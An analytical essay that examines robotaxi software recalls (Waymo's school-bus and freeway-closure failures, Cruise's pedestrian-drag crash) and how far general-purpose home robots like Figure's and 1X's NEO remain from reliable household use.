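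This failure was probably easier to remove than most because a closed gate is in plain view and the right response is almost always to stop. The school-bus case was harder because there were reasons both to stop and to go.

### The school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still on.

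Waymo explains how this happened in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had for some time included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on when it should have stayed where it was.

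The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. Engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they would prioritise staying stopped for a school bus. It filed the recall on 10 December, by which time it knew of 12 citations for this behaviour but no collisions.

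NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a media report about one car. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car leaving a side street, crossing in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turning left around the bus.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said he believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more violations in November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. That can't explain the violation the district recorded after 17 November, which Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting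 Off School Buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, Austin had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) also counts the Atlanta cases from May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. This suggests that Waymo's explanation was incomplete, because any violation before that release must have had another cause.

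One of the January cases looks different. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

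While the Waymo waited for remote assistance to say whether the bus's signals were active, a fourth car passed. The remote agent wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by another car. Two days later, the district reported another incident, this time involving a bus on a special-needs route.

Nothing in these facts suggests that the Waymo passed the bus to get out of its way. It stopped correctly, sent a sensible query and received a wrong answer. So the November update may have worked as intended without stopping Waymo's cars from passing school buses. People were driving the other five vehicles that illegally passed the bus that morning.

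On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Waymo's reply is decent evidence that the problem has shrunk. Austin's 23 violations came in about five months, so at that rate there would have been roughly 20 more in the school months between March and November, and having none would be very unlikely by chance. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, so there may have been violations without citations. If the improvement is real, it seems to have come from changes Waymo made after the one covered by the recall.

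The failure counts as contained for now. The cars still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, which limits the danger, but there is too little public evidence to show that the violations have stopped.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless cars began using California's freeways in November 2025. The following spring, cars there and in Arizona started driving into construction zones. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix passed a ramp-closure sign and entered a freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars detect closures.

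These measures did not prevent more incidents. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered active roadworks by driving between the cones that marked a closed lane. A passenger on one of that month's trips told CBS San Francisco that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that police chased the car.

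Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the incidents to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. For example, a car might have moved away from a slow lorry and treated a gap between two cones as free space.

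The update addressed both causes. It made cars better at recognizing roadworks, gave roadworks priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be driving through them. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

Sources differ on when freeway service resumed. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives July, but the recall report, which Waymo amended on 2 July, gives 25 June. The recall report is the better source because Waymo knows when its own cars went back. July may be when service resumed more widely, since Waymo only "began to resume" freeway driving on 25 June and didn't finish updating its cars until 29 June.

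The incidents in Waymo's next freeway recall began on 1 October, 14 weeks after service resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases of cars in closed lanes by 6 November and three more on 9 November, when three Waymos entered a construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo briefly drove onto the hard shoulder before police blocked its way.

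California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo has to show that it has corrected the problems before the department will lift the ban. It stopped freeway service in its other markets a week after the ban, and on 19 November it filed a second recall, for 4,488 vehicles. None of the autumn closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November Waymo still had not finished a remedy.

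The number of incidents is a poor measure of how much the June update achieved. Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days, presumably because cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closures, so the 13 are closer to three independent failures. This clustering also makes a repair hard to check, since a fleet can drive on freeways for weeks without meeting a closure it can't handle, and then fail several times in one night.

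Waymo has contained the failure by keeping its cars off freeways. For a taxi service that uses freeways, the failure remains unsolved until a fix has worked at many closures.

### Floods, police signals, power cuts and smoke

Waymo responded to a flood in a similar way. On 20 April 2026 an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed down instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The floodwater carried it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). The same day, Waymo used its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This interim remedy works only as well as Waymo can predict where water will collect.

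The failure with the police officer happened on 8 May 2026, when officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction. A Waymo stopped when one of them signalled. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. This appears to be the Austin crash in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), in which the Waymo was travelling at 8 miles per hour and an officer had waved the other car through. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, so the repair has been in full use for only a few weeks.

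In the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars had a reasonable rule for each junction, but remote staff couldn't keep up with requests from the whole fleet. Waymo programs its cars to treat dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. The cars sometimes also send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, according to a company statement quoted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

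Such a system can jam suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark junction after every three minutes of driving, and 70 remote workers take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at one junction in four, they send at most 83 requests a minute and the workers keep up. If they ask at every junction, the workers can keep only 420 cars moving at any moment, while the other 580 wait at junctions for about four minutes each.

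Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early on and would now send cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks compares the checks to a debugging feature that should have become unnecessary before Waymo deployed so many cars. The comparison is reasonable but may understate their value, because a check that prevents a collision is useful even if it doesn't scale. Removing the checks is an improvement only if the cars can now judge dark junctions well enough without them.

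On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox car drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by thick smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that it found no similar case in its records. The company had its fleet avoid active fires and released an update on 15 July to improve smoke detection. With only 105 affected cars, Zoox may wait a long time for another such scene to test the repair.

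### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. It was designed to stay still after some collisions and pull out of traffic after others. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her. Pulling out of traffic is normally a safety measure, but here it made her injury worse.

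Cruise recalled 950 cars and developed an update that it said would have kept the car still. Engineers can fairly easily show in simulation that a repair would have worked in the case that prompted it, but showing that it works in general takes much longer. Cruise estimated that a similar crash could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. To show with 95% confidence that the update had lowered that rate, the company would have needed between 30 million and 300 million miles without a repeat.

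Cruise's update never ran in driverless service, because the company had paused that service and put the update only in its supervised test cars. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025 (NHTSA, *PE23018 Close Resume*, 2025).

### Why fixes fail

Several of these failures began with a conflict between two reasonable rules. A car should wait for school buses but avoid blocking them. It should keep away from hazards on a freeway but stay out of closed lanes. After a crash it should clear the road, unless someone is under the car. Engineers can set the right priority for a conflict they know about, but fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, and a pair may conflict only in a situation that nobody has tested.

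Learned software may make such conflicts harder to find, because its priorities aren't written down as rules that engineers can read. A change to one part can also create a conflict elsewhere. In the school-bus case, Waymo changed the cars' predictions, and a previously harmless feature began sending the cars past buses.

Other failures happened because the car lacked context that a person would normally have. Someone who sees a police officer signal "stop" remembers the signal when a van drives between them. A driver who has never met a rolling roadblock can still guess that an officer weaving a patrol car across the lanes wants traffic to stay behind. Engineers can add a memory of officers who are hidden from view or teach the software about rolling roadblocks, but each addition covers only part of what people infer from general knowledge. A more general model might infer more of this without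 a separate fix for each case. Correct behaviour in situations absent from its training would be evidence that it does.

A repair can also work perfectly without ending the failure, because a failure can have more than one cause. Suppose a fleet passes stopped school buses 20 times a month, 12 times because of one faulty rule and eight times for other reasons. Fixing the rule cuts the total to eight. If the fleet's mileage then doubles, the total rises to 16, and the problem appears to have hardly changed. Waymo's mileage roughly doubled, from about two million miles a week in October 2025 to four million in March 2026, so counts of violations in that period understate any improvement in the rate.

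When a fleet grows, rare requests for help also become frequent, as the power cut showed, and so do rare human mistakes. If remote agents wrongly clear a car to pass a school bus once in every 5,000 such requests, the mistake will happen about once every eight years in a fleet that sends 50 of these requests a month, and about once a month in a fleet that sends 5,000.

### Are recalls a sign of progress?

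In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson calls recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as the company moves into more complex driving. AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) is more critical, saying that Waymo has repeatedly discovered weaknesses through incidents on the road and patched them afterwards.

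The record gives Waymo some support. Waymo found the first case of the school-bus defect through its own monitoring, three weeks before NHTSA opened an investigation. It could correct every car within two weeks of starting the update, which nobody can do for human drivers. It also pulled its cars off freeways in May without waiting for an order. If rare situations are as numerous as they seem, even a careful company will learn about some failures only when they happen, so a manufacturer that never issued a recall might be looking less hard.

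Some incidents may not require a fix. In Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked car and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would, according to its model, have hit her at about 14. NHTSA is still examining whether the car was driving suitably for a street near a school. If Waymo's account is right, approaching more slowly might have helped, but better braking probably couldn't have prevented the collision.

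Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo had already failed twice to fix the school-bus problem by the time the NTSB stepped in. He asks how anyone can trust a company's word that a failure is fixed, and who should decide whether its cars keep running in the meantime. He suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used the districts' bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

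Koopman also argues that if the defect was old, Waymo either missed it or left it alone until outsiders complained, and that if it was new, the millions of safe miles before it were driven by different software and did not predict how the current software would behave around school buses. Waymo says the main cause was new. That doesn't undermine its overall injury record, which has stayed good through many software releases, but that record can't be used to predict how a new release will behave around school buses.

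Two of Koopman's arguments are weaker. He estimates that Waymo's cars might be ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus laws, but describes this as a rough calculation. The recall report also includes no encounter data to support Waymo's opposite claim, that the update made its cars better than human drivers. Koopman also says that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. But Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, as much as 8,000 people driving 250 miles each. Dozens of violations among 8,000 drivers would be much less alarming than dozens by one, so regulators would need to base penalties on violations per encounter.

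A reader who commented on Koopman's article also objected that if driverless cars prevent many injuries overall, it may be worth accepting that they do worse in a few rare situations. This is a good reason not to shut down the whole service over school buses, but a poor reason to run the cars past schools at 8 a.m., because Waymo could have given up those few hours and kept nearly all of the benefit.

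Waymo's recalls are compatible with a good safety process. The evidence against its process is that Waymo twice returned to normal operation before showing that a repair worked. A rule could require a company to drive a stated amount in the relevant conditions without the failure recurring before it calls the failure fixed, and to restrict operation until then. That would meet most of Koopman's criticism without treating every recall as a scandal.

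### Does each repair leave fewer failures to find?

Waymo filed more recalls in 2026 than in any earlier year, but it also drove many more miles. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June freeway recall as Waymo's sixth, and the two from November bring the total to eight. The first three, about a towed vehicle, poles, and gates and chains, concern failures from Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles. The other five came over roughly the next 300 million. The rate therefore fell from about one recall per 17 million miles to about one per 60 million.

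In the growth model, the expected total number of failures is proportional to exposure raised to the power b, and these figures give a b of about 0.5. That would mean Waymo is finding fewer new problems per mile as it drives more, with the rate falling roughly as fast as engineers have seen in other systems. But eight recalls is a small sample. If the true rate had not changed, there would still be about a 9% chance of three or more of the eight falling in those first 50 million miles.

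Recalls are also a crude measure of failures. One recall may cover a single event, as with the flood, or dozens, as with the school buses. Companies and regulators can become stricter about what requires a recall. Waymo's second freeway recall concerns much the same failure as its first, so it is evidence that an earlier repair failed, not that a new kind of failure has appeared.

Expansion also complicates the count because it makes new kinds of failure possible. Waymo's cars, for example, could enter closed freeway lanes only once they drove on freeways. A company that keeps adding cities and road types may find new failures at a steady rate even if it is rapidly removing the ones in its older areas. To separate the two effects, researchers would track the same kind of driving over time, such as city streets in Phoenix, and count only failures of a kind that had not occurred there before.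 The rate of these new failures should fall slowly, as rare cases run out, if each repair helps only with the case that prompted it, and faster if repairs also help the software handle related situations.

To judge a repair, researchers need to know how many times the cars met the situation as well as how many times they failed. Waymo told a local television station in January 2026 that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, Blad reports. If 3,000 of those involve a stopped bus, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped buses. A test of that size is practical, unlike the tests needed for deaths.

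It works only if someone detects the violations. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while Atlanta relies on people to notice violations. A count that combines cities with and without cameras could fall even if the cars had not improved. Waymo could review its own recordings of every encounter, but an outside check of a sample would make the result more credible.

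In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the necessary data. The request covers how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the software version and any remote assistance in each incident, and every relevant design change since March 2020. Investigators could use these records to calculate the violation rate before and after each update, and to count how many of the remaining violations began with a wrong answer from a person assisting remotely.

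## Why are general-purpose domestic robots further from mass use?

Robot vacuums have reached tens of millions of homes since the first Roomba went on sale in 2002, but nobody sells a robot that can tidy any given kitchen by itself. When the American company Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026, it completed 56% of its chores, well short of 90%. The chores were picking up toys, folding towels and making beds, which are all fairly forgiving tasks.

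### Why robot vacuums succeeded

A robot vacuum does one job, and its owner can tolerate small mistakes. If it misses a patch under the table on Monday, it will probably clean it on Tuesday. It can get around a chair without recognizing it, by bumping into a leg and turning. It is light and slow enough to hit an ankle without causing injury, and sensors on its underside stop it at the top of the stairs. When it gets stuck on a cable, the owner frees it at no cost to the manufacturer. Owners also learn to pick up their socks before running it, which makes the robot's operating domain easier.

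A robot that tidies kitchens has few of these advantages. It has to recognise hundreds of kinds of object and put each where it belongs. Its arms must be strong enough to lift a full pan, which makes them strong enough to hurt someone. It can break a glass or leave a knife within a child's reach, and running it again the next day won't undo the damage.

Every kitchen is also different. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement from the robotics AI start-up Physical Intelligence, calls this the biggest challenge in robotics. Robots can already dance and do acrobatics, but even a simple task is harder in a new place with new objects.

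### How a robot turns images into motion

Many developers now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces commands for the robot's joints. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe Physical Intelligence's model of April 2026, which works roughly like this:

1. The robot collects images from up to four cameras, along with a few seconds of earlier frames and the positions of its joints.
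2. A planning model turns a general instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", into the next step, such as "open the fridge door".
3. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. This helps because the words "open the fridge door" don't specify how to grip the handle.
4. The main model combines all of this. A smaller network attached to it starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 joint commands, enough for one second of movement on most of the robots.
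5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model plans again from newer images.

The model replans two or three times a second, so the robot can respond when a towel slips. The model learns how to respond from examples, without anyone writing a rule for that case.

Most of the examples come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arms through a task while a computer records the images and the matching joint commands. The model then learns to predict the commands from the images. As with a car that has only copied good drivers, small errors can lead the robot into situations that its demonstrations never covered, so developers also let it practise. Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π\*0.6, by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to better results. The company describes this as a way to raise both the success rate and the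 work done per hour.

Practice produces many clumsy attempts, and a model that copies them all may become clumsy too. Ai and colleagues deal with this by labelling each attempt with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they prompt the model for fast, mistake-free work of quality 5. To test whether the labels helped, they trained models with and without them on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their laundry demonstrations. The models trained with labels kept improving as worse data was added, while the extra data could make the others perform worse.

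People can also teach the model a new task by talking it through the steps. Ai and colleagues had no robot demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, so a person gave the robot instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". After they trained the planning model on those instructions, the robot did the task about as well on its own as it had with the person's help.

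### How often do robots succeed in unfamiliar homes?

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, but not reliably. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 long, simulated household tasks, the winning team's system was built on π0.5 and scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items away and wiping up spills, and it followed far more of the instructions correctly than the two earlier models did. Across all their experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot. They say they can't be sure which tasks were new, because such a large dataset may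 contain similar actions under other names.

Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model is easier to interpret because its rules were strict. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company set the scoring rules beforehand and, for each task, used the same version of the model in every home. The robot had practised the three chores elsewhere, but not with the toys, towels or beds in these homes. To pass all three, it had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels with corners meeting within an inch, and pull pillows and a smooth duvet to the top third of the bed. Figure gave no credit for a partly finished chore and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure.

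Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot passed 237 of 420 trials. The trials averaged 14 per home, so the result doesn't depend on a single home. Passing doesn't mean the robot was quick, because the limit was one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. It could take 15 minutes to pick up 15 toys and still pass.

Its reliability at each step was much better than 56%. If it had that success rate at collecting 14 toys, and each toy was an independent risk, it must have handled each one correctly about 96% of the time. Households care about the whole chore, though. The table shows what a household that wants three chores a day could expect:

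| Success rate per chore | Failed chores |
|---|---|
| 56% | 9 a week |
| 90% | 2 a week |
| 99% | 1 every five weeks |
| 99.9% | 1 a year |

Many people would accept a badly folded towel every five weeks but would be less tolerant of a broken window or a pan left on a hot stove. Figure's test included no stoves, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a household product would also have to work safely around children, pets, stairs and fragile objects.

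### What people can buy

NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X, is the best-known humanoid for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that 1X planned to start US deliveries in 2026 and expand to other countries from 2027. 1X does not appear to have published how many it has delivered or what share of the work in customers' homes is teleoperated.

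A Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled every task. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November 2026, describes one of the early press tests. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person was making the decisions, so the slowness and the near-fall came from limits of the robot and its controls.

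1X has improved the robot since then, but SMARTmania still expects the first owners' robots to do only basic tasks alone. For anything else, an owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates NEO remotely, and 1X also uses these sessions to train its model. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't complete a task lasting more than 30 seconds on its own, and reports that the Chinese company Unitree also tells customers to expect teleoperation for most tasks.

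Teleoperation is a far more expensive fallback than the remote assistance robotaxis use. Waymo has one agent on duty for every 43 cars, but a NEO operator can control only one robot at a time. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 25 hours, with nothing left over for the robot. 1X can afford this for a few early customers as a way to collect data. To make money from millions of subscribers, it needs NEO to do nearly everything without an operator.

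Figure doesn't yet sell a home robot. Its clearest record of work comes from a BMW factory in South Carolina, where its Figure 02 robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot. This was useful work, at about one part every 50 seconds, but the robot repeated one task behind safety barriers.

Other companies are making humanoids in much larger numbers. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that the Chinese firm AgiBot shipped about 8,400 in the first half of 2026. That was 44% of the world total, which implies that about 19,000 were shipped worldwide. PrimeBOT, which sells personal robots in China for about $3,000, doubled its cumulative output from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks that autumn. These figures show that factories can build humanoids cheaply, but they don't show that the robots do housework. Unitree's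 founder expects shops and other commercial services to adopt robots faster than households.

Shipments are a poor measure of use. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were doing actual work. Most of the others were for entertainment. Even if all 20,000 had been doing chores in American homes, they would have served about one household in 6,500. Mass deployment to 10% of households would take about 13 million robots.

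### Which failures remain?

Engineers have found ways to limit several of these robots' failures, but none of the failures below counts as removed:

| Failure | What limits it now | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Getting stuck in clutter | Training on varied homes, help from the owner | Contained |
| Dropping or crushing things | Force limits, a choice of easy objects | Contained for toys and towels, open for delicate work |
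| Failing to recover from a mistake | Practice, remote operators | Contained, unless the damage is permanent |
| Falling on someone | Light bodies, distance from people | Open for full-size walking robots in homes |
| Collapsing when the power stops | Barriers, wheels | Open for walking robots in homes |
| Worn-out hands and joints | Simple grippers, repairs | Contained in factories, little evidence from homes |
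| Strangers seeing into the home | Permission, blurring, no-go areas | Contained |

Navigation has improved a good deal. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that its robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms using only first-person video filmed by people. Getting stuck is also a mild failure if someone is home to help, but it matters more to an elderly person who lives alone and can't move a 30-kilogram robot out of a doorway.

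Robots have also become better at recovering from mistakes, because developers now train them on failed attempts and on recordings of people stepping in to correct them. This helps when a robot misses a toy and can reach for it again, but not when it drops a glass and the glass breaks, so with breakable things the robot has to avoid the first mistake.

Wear gets less attention because it rarely shows up in a demonstration. A hand that closes 1,000 times a day will close more than a million times during NEO's three-year warranty. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most working robots still have two parallel fingers or a suction cup, and π0.7's robots all use two-fingered grippers. Simple grippers can do many chores but will struggle with tools made for five fingers, such as scissors.

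Teleoperation limits many of the other failures but creates the privacy problem. According to SMARTmania, a 1X operator can connect only after the owner schedules a session and grants access, and lights on NEO's head change colour while someone is controlling it. 1X also promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. These measures should prevent the worst intrusions, but operators could still see private items such as letters on the kitchen table, and the robot can't clean a bathroom that the owner has marked as off limits.

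### Does dexterity need a sense of touch?

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training robots on the wrong data. He says machine learning succeeded at recognising speech, labelling images and producing text after engineers converted the raw signals into forms that kept the important information. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. People have long known how to record and transmit sounds, pictures and words, but have no comparable way to record touch. Video of human hands shows how the fingers move, but a model trained on it doesn't learn how hard they press or when an object starts to slip.

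People rely heavily on that information. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

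She still lit the match, though. A commenter on the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well below what many manual jobs require, and that nobody without touch could pick out the right object from a bag they can't see into. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which jobs a robot must do. A household could get a lot of use from a robot that folds laundry but can't find keys at the bottom of a bag.

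Figure's test is weak evidence against Brooks because its chores require little sense of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots trained by demonstration are precise to about one to three centimetres. Holson explains that towels and T-shirts suit these robots because folding them takes little force and a camera can see whether the grip is good. Figure's tolerance for the corners of a towel was one inch (2.5 cm), which is within Holson's range.

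Physical Intelligence's results are more of a challenge to Brooks. Its π0.7 model peels vegetables, slices courgettes and makes espresso using only camera images and joint positions. Joint positions do provide a crude sense of touch, since a gripper that stops closing early is probably holding something. Brooks had also cited Holson's list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old could do as examples of what humanoids would need to manage. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported that it had solved several tasks from this "Robot Olympics" by giving its model extra training. π0.7 can do some of them without extra training, including turning a shirt inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich.

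So Brooks seems to have underestimated how much a robot can learn without touch sensors, though he may still be right that it needs them for the last few nines of reliability. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a large two-armed robot on which it had never practised folding, and compared it with ten expert teleoperators who were also new to folding with that robot. The model succeeded 80% of the time and the people 80.6%. People fold shirts almost perfectly with their own hands, so many of the operators' failures must come from the robot's body, its controls or their lack of practice with it. A better model could overcome some of these problems, but perhaps not the robot's inability to feel the cloth.

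Developers are adding touch sensing anyway. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that uses fingertip sensors and palm cameras, so Brooks's description of the company as relying on vision alone is out of date. NEO's newer hands can sense touch and control their force, although *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) notes that good hands are of limited use until the robot can work reliably by itself. The new sensors also don't add touch data to Figure's huge collection of human video, so its robots have to learn about touch from their own, much more limited experience.

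Brooks also objects that robots learn to map what they sense now to what they do now, while people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This objection applies less to newer models. In π0.7, one model plans the steps, another carries them out, and the robot keeps a short memory of what it has seen. The robot can detect with its cameras that a step has gone wrong, but often later than a person who feels the object slipping.

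### Will more data close the gap?

Researchers who build these models expect them to improve with more data, much as language models did. On this view, each home adds objects and layouts that nobody would have thought to set up in a laboratory, and training one model on data from many homes can improve every robot that runs it. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says the company has already shown that its models can control many types of robot and work in completely new environments.

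The best evidence for this view is a comparison that Figure ran alongside its main result. It trained a second model on the same demonstrations of the three chores, but skipped the initial training on video of people's everyday activities. That model passed only about 8% of its trials, compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. The variety of the data matters as well as the quantity. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when they removed the most varied fifth of its robot data than when they removed a random fifth.

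Figure reports a more than sixfold improvement in its success rate, which corresponds to roughly halving the failure rate, from 92% to 44%. To reach 99% success, Figure would have to halve the failure rate another five or six times. The first halving came from adding a huge amount of new data, and later ones may be harder because the remaining failures will be rarer and more varied.

Figure can collect more data. Леви reports that more than 86,000 people a week record their daily activities for the company, adding about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. Ten thousand home robots working for an hour daily would produce only 10,000 hours a day. But the robots' hours would be more useful in some ways, because they would include the forces on their joints and the mistakes the robots actually make. When owners request a human operator for tasks their robot can't do,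 they also pick out the rare cases that developers most need.

Commercial use provides some support too. According to Physical Intelligence, a company that packs orders with its models reported in February 2026 that each new generation had significantly improved reliability. The company also said the latest model reduced fatigue for its remote intervention team, so it still had people stepping in, even though packing orders is a much narrower job than housework.

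In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a waitlist for wider access to its latest models, which had been available to robot makers that became its partners. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* argues that this could speed up the whole field, because start-ups could concentrate on hardware and customers while the model's developer learns from their experience. That would help most if the start-ups' robots are good enough for people to keep using them. Physical Intelligence had no revenue that month, when it was negotiating a valuation of about $20 billion, and it told reporters that real-world robotic applications "are not easy" (Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

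### The danger of falling robots

A heavy robot is dangerous when it falls, and better hands and more data won't change that. Brooks explains that today's walking humanoids balance by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. If the correction fails, the legs are still moving fast and can hit anyone nearby. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, but few kitchens are large enough for that.

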